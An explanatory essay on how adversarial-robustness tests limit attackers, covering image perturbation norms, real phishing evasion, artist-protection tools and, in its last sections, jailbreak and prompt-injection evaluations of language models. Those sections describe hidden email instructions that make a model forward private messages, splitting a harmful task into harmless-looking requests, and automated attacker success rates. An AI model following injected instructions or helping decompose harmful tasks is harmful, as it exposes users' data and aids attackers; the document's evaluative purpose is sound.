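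However, the first of these gains, about 12 percentage points, came with a 20-point drop in accuracy on unaltered images. The protection may also do little against an attacker who can try several methods, because a network's accuracy against such an attacker can't exceed its accuracy against the most effective method. The kaleidoscope attack alone reduces accuracy to 0.3% for the ResNet-50 with L2 training and to 8.1% for the ViT-base with L-infinity training. Average accuracy across attacks is a better measure than worst-case accuracy when the defender doesn't know which attack will come and the attacker can't test the model beforehand.

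Norm training can lower accuracy even when nobody optimizes the distortion. On random versions of the eight distortions, the undefended ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 55.2%, compared with 40.6% after L-infinity training. Croce and colleagues found that an undefended network classified 74.4% of very foggy CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 22.0% to 38.8% for three networks with L-infinity training.

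Fog is an unusually bad case for these defenses. On CIFAR-10 images with many kinds of random damage, one leading network from 2021 with L-infinity training averaged 82.82% accuracy, compared with 73.46% for a standard network. The 2021 network was also larger and had extra training data, so L-infinity training may not explain the whole difference. On ImageNet, a network with L-infinity training scored 36.09% on damaged images, below the 39.48% of a standard network.

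Norm training therefore protects best against optimized distortions, especially those that resemble fine noise. Croce and colleagues also value it for reasons unrelated to attackers, such as making networks easier to interpret and their features more useful for other tasks.

### What the older results say about newer networks

Most figures from 2019 and 2020 describe ResNet-50 networks on 100 categories, and some conclusions no longer hold. In 2019, undefended networks scored far below those with norm training. By 2023, several undefended networks did better than a norm-trained ResNet-50, and larger ones generally outperformed smaller ones. For example, ConvNeXt-V2 networks with 29, 89 and 198 million parameters scored 9.8%, 14.9% and 19.1% respectively.

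The advantage of L2 over L-infinity training also depends on the data. Kaufmann and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 50 million synthetic images, a method that also produced the current RobustBench leader for L2. Against unforeseen attacks, the network trained with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 scored 51.5%, and the one trained with an L2 limit of 0.5 scored 51.2%. Without the synthetic images and with larger limits, L-infinity training scored 41.5% and L2 training scored 45.8%. Better training against norm-limited attacks seems to have improved protection against other attacks too, but the networks still fail on nearly half the images.

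The leading L-infinity network for CIFAR-10 appeared after these tests, and RobustBench measures only robustness to L-infinity attacks, L2 attacks and random damage. Its top ImageNet scores have risen little since 2023. One ConvNeXt-base with L-infinity training scores 55.82% under AutoAttack, less than 4 percentage points below the current leader. Its accuracy on unaltered images is nearly the same as that of the ConvNeXt-base Kaufmann and colleagues tested. The tested network classified only 22.3% of images correctly under the unforeseen attacks, so the leader would probably also misclassify most images under these attacks. Running the eight attacks on the leader, with AutoAttack's stronger search methods, would settle the question.

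## Deployed systems: what attackers do and where changes must stay unnoticed

The defenses in the previous section fail against many changes outside their distance limit. How serious this is depends on what real attackers do. Most attackers that researchers have observed make changes anyone could see, because the people who see the result either don't mind or have no original to compare it with.

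### What an attacker is free to submit

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they can submit. Some must start from a particular input, such as one photograph, while others can create their own. Attackers also differ in what the result must look like to a person.

| Attacker's freedom | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
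| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | Pirated sports broadcasts |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | Phishing pages |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain message or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares the stream with the original broadcast. The stream still has to show the match, but it can look different. Pirates crop the picture, film a television screen or hide a movie inside a 360-degree video. Viewers can see these changes and tolerate them. Someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a person can also alter them visibly, as long as the person stays recognizable.

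Gilmer and colleagues illustrate non-suspicious input with a television advertisement that hides a command for a voice assistant. They admit that the example assumes someone is listening and the assistant does not answer out loud. Phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords, are a clearer case. The victim has to believe the page is genuine but rarely has the real one open to compare.

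Spammers only have to deliver their advertisement, which they sometimes draw as an image from scratch, and malware only has to run. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything, and Gilmer and colleagues cite a successful attack on the iPhone X's face recognition.

They also looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable change, and in 2018 found no compelling example. Subtlety often makes an attack easier to deny or lets it continue for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one, or start from a different input. A norm limit turns this preference into a strict requirement.

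To show how much the extra freedom helps an attacker, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which resists changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They changed only background pixels a small distance from the pen strokes, so the digits stayed readable. The network's robust accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, and half the time this caused an error within six tries. That attack used no knowledge of the network or its training data.

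### Knocking over a stop sign

Papers on small perturbations often describe an attacker who alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues ask why anyone would choose this method. A subtle perturbation takes expertise and a lot of work, may not transfer to the model in the car, and has to keep working as the light and viewing angle change. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against any model.

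Signs also blow over in the wind, and some intersections lack a sign they should have, so designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing stop signs even if no one attacks the signs. The argument is weaker for an attacker who wants to mislead cars for weeks, because someone will probably report a fallen sign. Even then, the attacker may need only stickers or scratches that look like ordinary vandalism.

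Other popular examples have similar problems. A driver could design a license plate that a traffic camera misreads, but a person may review the photograph. Sprays meant to overexpose the plate in photographs would defeat the reviewer too. An attacker could alter a check so that a machine reads a larger amount, but traditional forgery may pay better because the bank will reverse the payment sooner if a teller can see the real amount in the picture.

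The cost of a defense matters as well. If a defense lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by a percentage points and raises it on attacked inputs by b points, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of attacked inputs is above

a / (a + b)

With a loss of 3 points and a gain of 40, the threshold is 3/43, or about 7%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one real defense had a threshold of 7.1%. To justify using it, its users would have to expect at least 7.1% of inputs to be attacks of the kind used in the test. This calculation counts every error equally, although a single error may do far more harm in some systems than in others.

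Goodfellow disagrees in part with his co-authors, arguing that for security, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models. Errors caused by small gradient-based perturbations are easy to find, repeat and reuse. His view supports defending against these perturbations where attackers have the skill and access to use them, so it matters what attackers actually do.

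### One hundred pages from a phishing detector

At a July 2022 seminar on machine-learning security, several participants from industry remarked that real attackers guess. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues tried to check this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples.

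They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to compare a page's appearance with the websites of known brands. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to review them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues picked 100 of the others, and two researchers tried to work out how each had confused the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the results:

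| Apparent tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No visual logo | 13 |
| Different visual logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "Log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tactics. Anyone who can edit a web page can use these tactics, and according to Apruzzese and colleagues, attackers have known them for decades. Some, such as cropping a page or stretching a logo, would exceed a norm limit because they move edges.

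The sample does not fully support the study's title. The pages came from one company in one month, and the researchers could only infer the tactics from the pages' appearance. Yuan and colleagues point out that certainty would require asking the criminals. A blurry logo may be a deliberate trick or just a bad copy, and Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not predict. They also say they cannot prove whether real attackers compute gradients. The sample does show that a deployed detector has trouble with pages that can be made without an optimizer.

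### Erasing a logo or perturbing it

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, ran six published research detectors on a much larger sample of 451,514 real phishing pages from a two-year period. They then examined 1,000 pages that each detector had missed. For the four detectors that rely on logos, visible changes such as a missing, recolored or repositioned logo accounted for 35% to 76% of the misses.

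These figures include changes that may have nothing to do with evasion. For Phishpedia, one of the detectors, 19% of the misses involved outdated logos. The criminals may have copied an old version of the website.

The other missed pages had logos that looked similar to the genuine ones, and Ji and colleagues suggest that some attackers may be making subtle changes to stay below the detection threshold. Phishpedia scores how similar two logos are and reports a match at 0.83 or higher. Of 206 missed pages with similar logos, 190 scored between 0.6 and 0.83. This is weak evidence that attackers deliberately adjusted the logos to evade detection, because every missed logo has to score below the threshold and the range is wide.

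The SSIM scores are another reason for doubt. When Ji and colleagues compared the 206 logos with genuine ones, all scored below 0.7, whereas a logo with an imperceptible change would normally score close to 1. However, they had to guess which genuine logo each criminal had started from, and a wrong guess would lower the score.

They also compared simple edits with gradient attacks directly. They took genuine pages from 110 brands, altered the logos and gave the pages slightly misspelled web addresses, so that a detector should report them as phishing. These are some of the detection rates for Phishpedia and PhishIntention, a related detector with additional checks:

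| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Blurred | 32.2% | 9.2% |
| Letters in a different case | 35.6% | 11.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 59.8% | 21.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 58.3% | 20.0% |

Removing the logo lowered Phishpedia's detection rate by 56 percentage points, compared with 9 for projected gradient descent. Stronger or better-targeted gradient attacks might have lowered it further, so the table does not show the worst an expert could achieve, but an ordinary criminal would have had little reason to try them.

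### Do the victims notice?

A page without a logo is useless to a criminal if it makes victims suspicious. Yuan and colleagues tested this with 470 people in the United States. Half saw ordinary phishing pages mixed with legitimate ones, and the other half saw legitimate pages mixed with pages that had evaded a detector. Some of the evasive pages came from the 100 described above, and the researchers made the rest. All participants knew the study was about phishing.

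Participants recognized 51% of the ordinary phishing pages and 63% of the real evasive ones. Evasion therefore seems to make phishing pages easier for people to spot, although the two sets covered different brands, which may explain part of the difference. Even though they were looking for phishing, participants missed more than a third of the evasive pages.

On the pages that the researchers made themselves, the size of a change was again a poor predictor of whether people noticed it. Participants recognized 85% of the pages with added typing errors, but only 50% to 56% of those with a new background image, extra pictures at the bottom or a visible password, about the same as for ordinary phishing. A background image alters far more pixels than a few misspelled words, but only three of the 89 comments that the researchers analyzed about such pages mentioned the background.

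An earlier study, *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), did not tell its 126 participants that it was about phishing. Some pages that had evaded a commercial detector deceived most participants, even IT experts, while most participants easily recognized others as phishing. A phisher needs a believable page. A small distance from the genuine page might help, but the victim never measures that distance.

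### Hiding the page from the machine

Some attackers avoid the detector altogether. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues) studied 1,551 malicious messages that got past every security filter at five companies over ten months. Many of the linked websites checked whether the visitor was a person or a security scanner, and showed scanners a harmless page. Other attackers put the link in a QR code, which the victim then opens on a personal phone, outside the company's defenses.

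The standard threat model assumes that the machine receives the whole input and that a person must not notice the attacker's change to it. These attackers instead show the full phishing page to the person and keep it from the machine, so no limit on the size of a perturbation describes the attack.

The attackers also prepared carefully, often registering websites weeks in advance because security products treat new ones as suspicious. Simple image edits therefore don't show that phishers lack skill. They may just put their effort into other parts of the attack.

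### Layers, guesses and access

A deployed model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detector, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' case studies, has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The upper layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not learn which message caused a block or whether a model was involved.

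Many laboratory attacks are harder to carry out without access to a model's internals. An attacker can still send the model inputs and learn from its answers, which researchers call a black-box attack. They commonly measure the effort by counting queries. Apruzzese and colleagues found this measure too simple when they looked at a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. The winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit its solution. The team in third place used 608 queries and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on attack algorithms. An attacker short of time might prefer the third-place team's approach.

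*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 AI practitioners in industry about outsiders' access to their systems. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders can both submit inputs and obtain the model, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported the access needed for a black-box attack.

About 36% of respondents allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, but eight of the eleven black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison needed that many.

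The survey measures opportunities for attack, not actual attacks. Respondents described their own systems, many skipped questions, and most of their companies were in Europe or North America. They may also have been unaware of some ways an attacker could gain access. An attacker without access can build a similar model, attack it and hope that the perturbation transfers, so Grosse and colleagues call for more research on transfer. They also asked how easily companies would detect an attack, but the answers were too uninformative to use.

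Laboratory attacks on deployed systems sometimes work. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies Gmail's malware detection, which uses a machine-learning model to identify file types, and examines how an attack on that model can weaken or bypass the whole system. This threat is serious, and the attack needs no visual limit because nobody looks at the bytes of an attached file. The study is a test by researchers, so it does not show that criminals use the method.

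There still seems to be no evidence of such criminal use. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It adds no new incident data but gives practical reasons to expect this lack of evidence, including that outsiders normally cannot query these systems or see their gradients.

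### Attacks that leave no record

Investigators are probably more likely to record some kinds of attack than others, so an absence of recorded attacks of one kind may not be strong evidence that they are rare. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks, half with visible changes and half with invisible ones. If investigators record 40% of the visible attacks and 2% of the invisible ones, the record contains 200 visible attacks and 10 invisible ones. Invisible attacks then make up less than 5% of the record, although they were half of all attacks.

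The phishing studies all have some version of this problem. Draganovic and colleagues describe one company's detector, which reports a page as phishing if its confidence that the page imitates a brand is high, sends the page to a human analyst if its confidence is in the middle, and treats the page as harmless if its confidence is low. An attack that fools the detector completely therefore never reaches an analyst, and a sample of the pages sent to analysts contains only partial successes.

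The messages Boulila and colleagues studied got past every filter, and the researchers know about them only because recipients reported them. Ji and colleagues started from web addresses that security companies, banks and internet providers had reported. A person or an automated system had therefore already recognized the attacks in each sample.

Victims can also discover an attack through its consequences. Someone who loses money after entering a password may report the page however subtle its changes were, so an imperceptible change does not guarantee that fraud goes unnoticed. Attacks are harder to discover this way when nobody traces their effects back to a single input, such as a prohibited picture that a filter lets through.

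Investigators who have the right page may still not recognize the attack method. The researchers who examined the 100 phishing pages did so by eye, so they could not have found an imperceptible perturbation. They might have attributed such a page's evasion of the detector to a blurry logo or to chance. To find hidden perturbations, investigators would have to run the page through the detector again and check whether the suspicious change fools it much more than random changes of the same size. Apruzzese and colleagues call for research on this kind of forensics.

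The argument from attackers' effort is less affected by these gaps in the records. If erasing a logo takes a minute and works better than a gradient attack, most phishers have no reason to use the gradient attack. This could change if detectors became much better at handling simple edits, or if software made optimized perturbations just as easy to produce.

### Tools that must not spoil the work they protect

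The best case for limiting how visible a change can be comes from people who alter their own work to protect it. Artists who post pictures online may alter them to try to stop companies or individuals from training image generators to copy their style. In the language of adversarial examples, the artist is the attacker and the generator is the target. A larger change would protect the picture better but could ruin it.

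Glaze, which Shan, Cryan and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes a picture so that a generator trained on it learns a different style. Nightshade, a 2024 tool from the same research group, aims to damage the generator by making it associate a word with the wrong kind of picture. Both tools limit LPIPS distance instead of a pixel norm, and the main tests used limits of 0.05 for Glaze and 0.07 for Nightshade.

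More than 1,000 artists answered surveys for Glaze, and most of those who judged the altered pictures found the changes at the lower settings acceptable. The developers warn that the changes are easier to see in pictures with flat colors and smooth backgrounds. This fits the contrast masking in Watson's model, and it means a single LPIPS limit does not suit every style of art equally well.

The artists' answers suggest that even here the protected image does not have to be indistinguishable from the original. The public usually sees only the protected version, and the artist can decide how much visible change is tolerable. The tool needs a limit on the loss of quality, which a perceptual distance can approximate better than a pixel norm.

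Later tests of the protection were less favorable. Hönig, Rando and colleagues showed people imitations of artists' styles and found that low-effort, widely available methods could overcome much of the protection from Glaze and two similar tools (*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, 2024). They also point out that artists cannot improve the protection on copies that others have already downloaded, while imitators can wait for better methods. In 2025, Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, which recognized pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and could remove much of the protection.

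AntiFake (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023) protects speakers by altering their recordings so that voice-cloning software produces a voice unlike theirs. *AntiFake* reported a protection rate above 95%, but *De-AntiFake* (2025) found that processing the recordings could undo much of such protection. Speakers cannot simply add more noise, because people still have to want to listen to the recordings.

An audio watermark is a hidden signal that lets software recognize a recording, for example as the output of an AI system. AudioSeal, a watermark that researchers at Meta and elsewhere presented in 2024, uses a training penalty based on auditory masking, the effect in which one sound makes another harder to hear. This is an intended use of a model of hearing, to keep changes from being noticed, since a watermark that annoys listeners has little commercial use. But when Wen and colleagues tested nine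 audio watermarks in 2025, none survived every distortion they tried.

In all these cases, the artist or speaker has to keep the quality of the work high, while the person who removes the protection only needs to keep enough of the content to be useful. A generator may still learn an artist's style from a picture that looks slightly worse, and a recording with a little added noise may still be good enough to clone a voice. A test that limits both sides' changes to the same small distance would make these protections look stronger than they are.

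## Safety evaluations of language models without a distance limit

Companies train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Researchers call a prompt that gets around this training a jailbreak. The attacker writes the whole prompt, so there is no original input that the prompt must stay close to. This attacker most resembles the thief with a stolen phone in the previous section, who can show the camera anything.

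### What remains of the attack problem

The standard attack problem starts from an input x with a correct label y and searches for a small perturbation δ. For a jailbreak, the search becomes

maximize J(g, M(x)) over all texts x

Here g is what the attacker wants, M(x) is the model's answer to the prompt x, and J measures how fully the answer provides g. The formula has no δ to measure and no correct label to check the answer against.

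*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a distance limit serves no purpose in these evaluations. Whether an image classifier's answer is wrong depends on the picture, so an altered picture has to stay close to the original. But a language model should never give certain harmful instructions, whatever the prompt.

Some attackers can also change the model. If a language model's weights are public, they can fine-tune it, or train it further on new examples, to remove its refusals while keeping the knowledge they want. Fine-tuning would be a pointless attack on an image classifier, since anyone can train a classifier to be wrong.

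Even without a distance limit, some harmful outputs should not count as successful attacks. If an attacker includes a harmful text in a prompt and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but gives the attacker no new information. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

Prompt injection comes closer to the older problem. The attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that a model will read while working for someone else. The document may have existed before the attacker changed it, and the user might look at it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives the example of an email whose hidden text tells the model to forward private messages. Counting changed characters would be a poor test of whether the user notices, because a long paragraph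 can be hidden while a single added sentence may be visible. The user may also have asked for a summary to avoid reading the email.

### Who decides whether an attack worked

An image classifier's answer either matches the label or does not. Researchers at first scored jailbreaks by searching the model's answers for fixed phrases, and most now use another language model to judge them. Rando and colleagues list several faults of these judges. Many count any answer that is not a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless to an attacker. Some attacks fool the judge as well as the model.

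A defense can also miss the same harmful answers as the judge used to evaluate it. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the judge flags 90 of them. An output filter built from the same judge blocks exactly those 90. The judge then flags none of the answers that get through, so the defense gets a perfect score even though ten harmful answers still reach the attacker.

Using several judges helps only partly. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports automated attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful goals. Three judge models voted on every apparent success. If each judge were wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong only about 10% of the time. But language models tend to make similar mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller. The vote also removes only false alarms,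 because the three judges never see harmful answers that the first check missed.

People also disagree about whether an attack on a language model succeeded, while they rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a panda. Soon after Fable 5 became generally available, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts, and Anthropic replied that the result was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

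A model that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test, so evaluators also have to measure how useful a model remains. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests and helped with 98.4% of permitted ones.

### Substitutes for a norm

Researchers have several ways to limit an attacker who writes text:

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
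| Edit distance | Changes to an existing text | Meaning, and prompts written from scratch |
| Fluency score | Text that looks like gibberish | Persuasive text in ordinary language |
| Number of attempts | Tries against the tested model | Skill, and practice on other models |
| Computing power or working time | The attacker's total effort | Cheap tricks that someone already knows |

Edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It has the same weakness as a pixel norm. Replacing one letter turns "The patient is now stable" into "The patient is not stable", which means the opposite. "She is out of danger" means nearly the same as the first sentence but is many edits away.

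The usual fluency score is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gives the T tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

perplexity = ( 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T) )^(1/T)

Perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverse token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4. If every token has a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity is 1,000. A limit on perplexity excludes the gibberish that optimization methods typically produce. But Rando and colleagues report that the strongest attacks often come from people, who use role-play, long conversations and persuasion. These attacks are fluent, so a perplexity limit can allow them while excluding weaker ones.

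Limits on the number of attempts are easy to state, and they matter in practice because a company may notice and block someone who keeps trying. The choice of limit can greatly change the result. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and an 87% chance in 200 attempts.

The count of attack attempts usually leaves out the attacker's preparation. Anthropic describes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then allowed it 200 attempts per scenario against the new ones. The training attempts do not count toward the 200. A criminal could also practice on a model that nobody monitors.

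*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds computing effort and attack complexity to the description of what an attacker can do. Real attackers face such limits, but the limits are harder to compare across studies than a norm, because an expert can do more in an hour than a beginner, and the same attack can take more or less computation depending on the software.

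### Why some researchers want simple limits back

Carlini and colleagues argue that the reason for studying robustness should determine the test. Protecting a spam filter from outsiders who lack access to the model requires a different test from finding the worst that a self-driving car could do.

Finding rare failures and measuring how far machines still are from human abilities are reasons to test language models too, even when no attacker is involved. A model that answers a question correctly but gets it wrong after a one-letter typo has a fault, whether or not anyone exploits it. An edit-distance limit of one or two characters would suit that test, provided someone checks that the edit has not changed the meaning.

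Carlini and colleagues defend norm limits mainly by arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. A similar argument applies to text. Suppose a test lets the attacker add only 20 tokens to each of 100 harmful requests, and the model complies with 30. An attacker who can write anything could use the same 30 prompts, so the model can withstand an unlimited attack on at most 70 requests. This limit holds only if the unlimited attacker can also find those prompts. If the test used the model's weights and real attackers can't see them, the model might withstand real attacks on more than 70 requests.

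Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini, are less optimistic and call even the small-perturbation problem largely unsolved after a decade. That is a fair description despite the progress since 2017, because the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench still fails on about a quarter of images when perturbations stay within the customary limit. They also argue that language models have made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

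Attacks on language models are hard to optimize partly because text is discrete. An attacker can follow the gradient to make a pixel slightly brighter, but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. Researchers also lack a formula for harm to optimize, so they often maximize the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to the request. Evaluating these attacks is also difficult, partly because companies update their models without notice, so nobody can repeat an experiment on the same version.

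Schwinn and colleagues make a related complaint. They want some studies to test narrow behavior that a simple program can check, such as whether a model uses slurs, instead of combining copyright infringement, fairness and toxicity in one score. If developers never trained a model to avoid copyright infringement, it will look weak on a combined score even when attacks do not change its behavior. Schwinn and colleagues also ask researchers to prioritize work with open models, shared software and public leaderboards over attacks on the newest commercial product.

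The most useful proposal is to test attacks on models that developers have trained to reveal a key only after a particular secret input. The attack has to find an input that works, and evaluators know in advance that one exists. If an attack finds the key in 30 of 100 such models, it has missed a known solution in the other 70. In an ordinary jailbreak test, a 30% success rate could mean that the model is safe on the other 70% of requests or that the attack is weak.

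Image researchers could check for weak attacks by removing the distance limit, since an attacker who may replace the whole picture must succeed. This check does not work for language models, where even unlimited attacks often fail without a lot of manual work, as Schwinn and colleagues note.

### Measuring a problem that no attacker poses

The opposite worry is that researchers choose a problem because it is easy to measure. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about the 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues, says small perturbations are popular because one short equation defines them and researchers can work on them without knowing the field in which a model will be used. A real attacker may do better by submitting ordinary inputs until one causes an error. The post's account of researchers' motives is speculation, but it fits Sen and colleagues' finding that about half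 of the well-known papers they checked used norms because earlier papers had.

Schwinn and colleagues give these arguments against their own position. A deployed language model has input and output filters, and the company may watch for suspicious users, so studying the model alone can miss weaknesses in how these parts work together. People found that rewording a harmful request was enough to get past most leading models of the time, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Because models improve so quickly, a defense that researchers develop on a simplified problem may be obsolete by the time it works.

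Real systems can include parts outside the model, such as filters, which also weaken one argument for simple limits. Rando and colleagues write that if researchers cannot make progress on carefully defined problems, there is little hope for the broader ones. This would follow if the same defense had to solve both, but a company can check a language model's answer before sending it, whereas an image classifier's label, such as "gibbon", gives a filter almost nothing to examine. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that text filters have shown strong results, while early attempts to detect small image perturbations mostly failed. Rando and colleagues reply that layered systems are hard for outsiders to test and may owe some of their apparent safety to secrecy.

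Jailbreaks are not necessarily easier to prevent than image errors, even though the model only has to avoid certain outputs. An attacker can split a harmful task into questions that each look harmless, so a rule against the complete answer never applies.

A test can still be measurable without restricting the input if it defines success precisely. Anthropic runs an automated attacker that tries to get a model to carry out cyberattacks in an isolated test environment, with up to 400 calls to the model. A program checks whether the attack achieved its goal, for example whether the files in a certain folder are now encrypted. The attacker can use any input, and nobody has to judge whether the answer sounds harmful. This meets much of what Schwinn and colleagues ask for without studying a threat that no attacker poses, although outsiders cannot repeat the test without access to the tasks and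 the model.

### One defense with and without the limit

The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues withstands most changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, but its robust accuracy fell to 0% when Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit and altered only the background.

The result within the limit supports a narrow, checkable claim that an attacker who stays within 0.3 will usually fail. It also lets researchers rank this network against others. The 0% result supports the practical decision not to rely on the network where an attacker only has to keep the digit readable. It is useless for ranking, because another network that fell to 0% would look equally bad even if it took far more work to break.

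No safety report discussed here gives a norm-limited score for a language model next to the results of human testers. Anthropic does report how Fable 5.1 fared against a fixed set of attacks, automated attackers that learn, and skilled people. The first two kinds of test both include hidden instructions in coding tasks:

| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks from public competitions | 15 | 0.3% chance of at least one |
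| Shade, earlier version | 200 | 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Shade, stronger version | 200 | 38 of 40 scenarios |

The first row alone would make the problem look nearly solved. However, the rows differ in their scenarios as well as in the quality of the attacker. Shade also had many more attempts, and Gray Swan had trained it on the scenarios used in the test. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model. Detectors that look for injected instructions reduced the last two results to 18 and 36 scenarios.

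The earlier version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts, but its successes were unevenly spread across scenarios. An even spread would have been about 18 successes per scenario, yet nine scenarios had none. The average therefore greatly overstates the risk for someone whose work resembles those nine.

The scores combine the results of two models. When a safety filter detects a possible cyberattack, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the answered requests in the first Shade test and about 64% in the second, and every successful attack went through it. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests in the first test and 2,826 in the second, and none led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but it is not a fair test of Fable 5.1 because the filter had already diverted the requests that looked most dangerous.

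Human testers at the company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. They never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. They reported 11 possible breaks, and in ten of them they split the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Four of those ten led to a working attack after a weaker model supplied the missing steps.

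The testers had either four successes or none, depending on how success is defined. Anthropic argues that each request was permissible and that less capable models could probably have produced comparable material. Someone defending the attacked software might count all four. The 74 hours of work don't yield a percentage, but the testers' account shows how a patient attacker would proceed, which a robust accuracy of 60% does not. A team with more time or other skills might find more.

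Automated attackers may also have improved relative to human attackers since Rando and Schwinn and their colleagues described them as weak. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in almost every scenario, at least where a program could check for success and the attacker could train beforehand. Anthropic did not give human testers the same 40 scenarios, so the results do not show whether Shade is better than people.

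### Attacker limits in the reports of 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in the same week of September as Anthropic's report. Both companies mostly limit how often or how long the attacker may try:

| Test | Limit on the attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, hidden instructions | 15 attempts from a fixed collection | 1.0% chance of a success |
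| Astra, hidden instructions | 15 attempts from a similar collection | 8.5% chance of a success |
| Fable 5.1, web browsing | 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios | 29 successes, or none with full safeguards |
| Astra, known jailbreaks | A fixed set of prompts | High refusal rates |
| Astra, jailbreaks over several turns | n attempts, all of which must fail | Better than earlier models |

The first two rows come from Gray Swan's benchmark, which is the closest thing here to a shared norm limit, but the collections held 1,804 and 1,810 attacks, and the models ran with different safeguards. Unlike a norm ball, the benchmark also favors some models over others. Anthropic explains that models attacked in the original competitions do worse on it because participants tailored their attacks to them, so Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison.

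Fixed attacks create a similar problem when a company compares a new model with an old one. OpenAI built its set of known jailbreaks from prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly. To test whether Astra had learned to resist more than the attacks it trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. In a separate article, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyberattack jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may come from how OpenAI chose the prompts.

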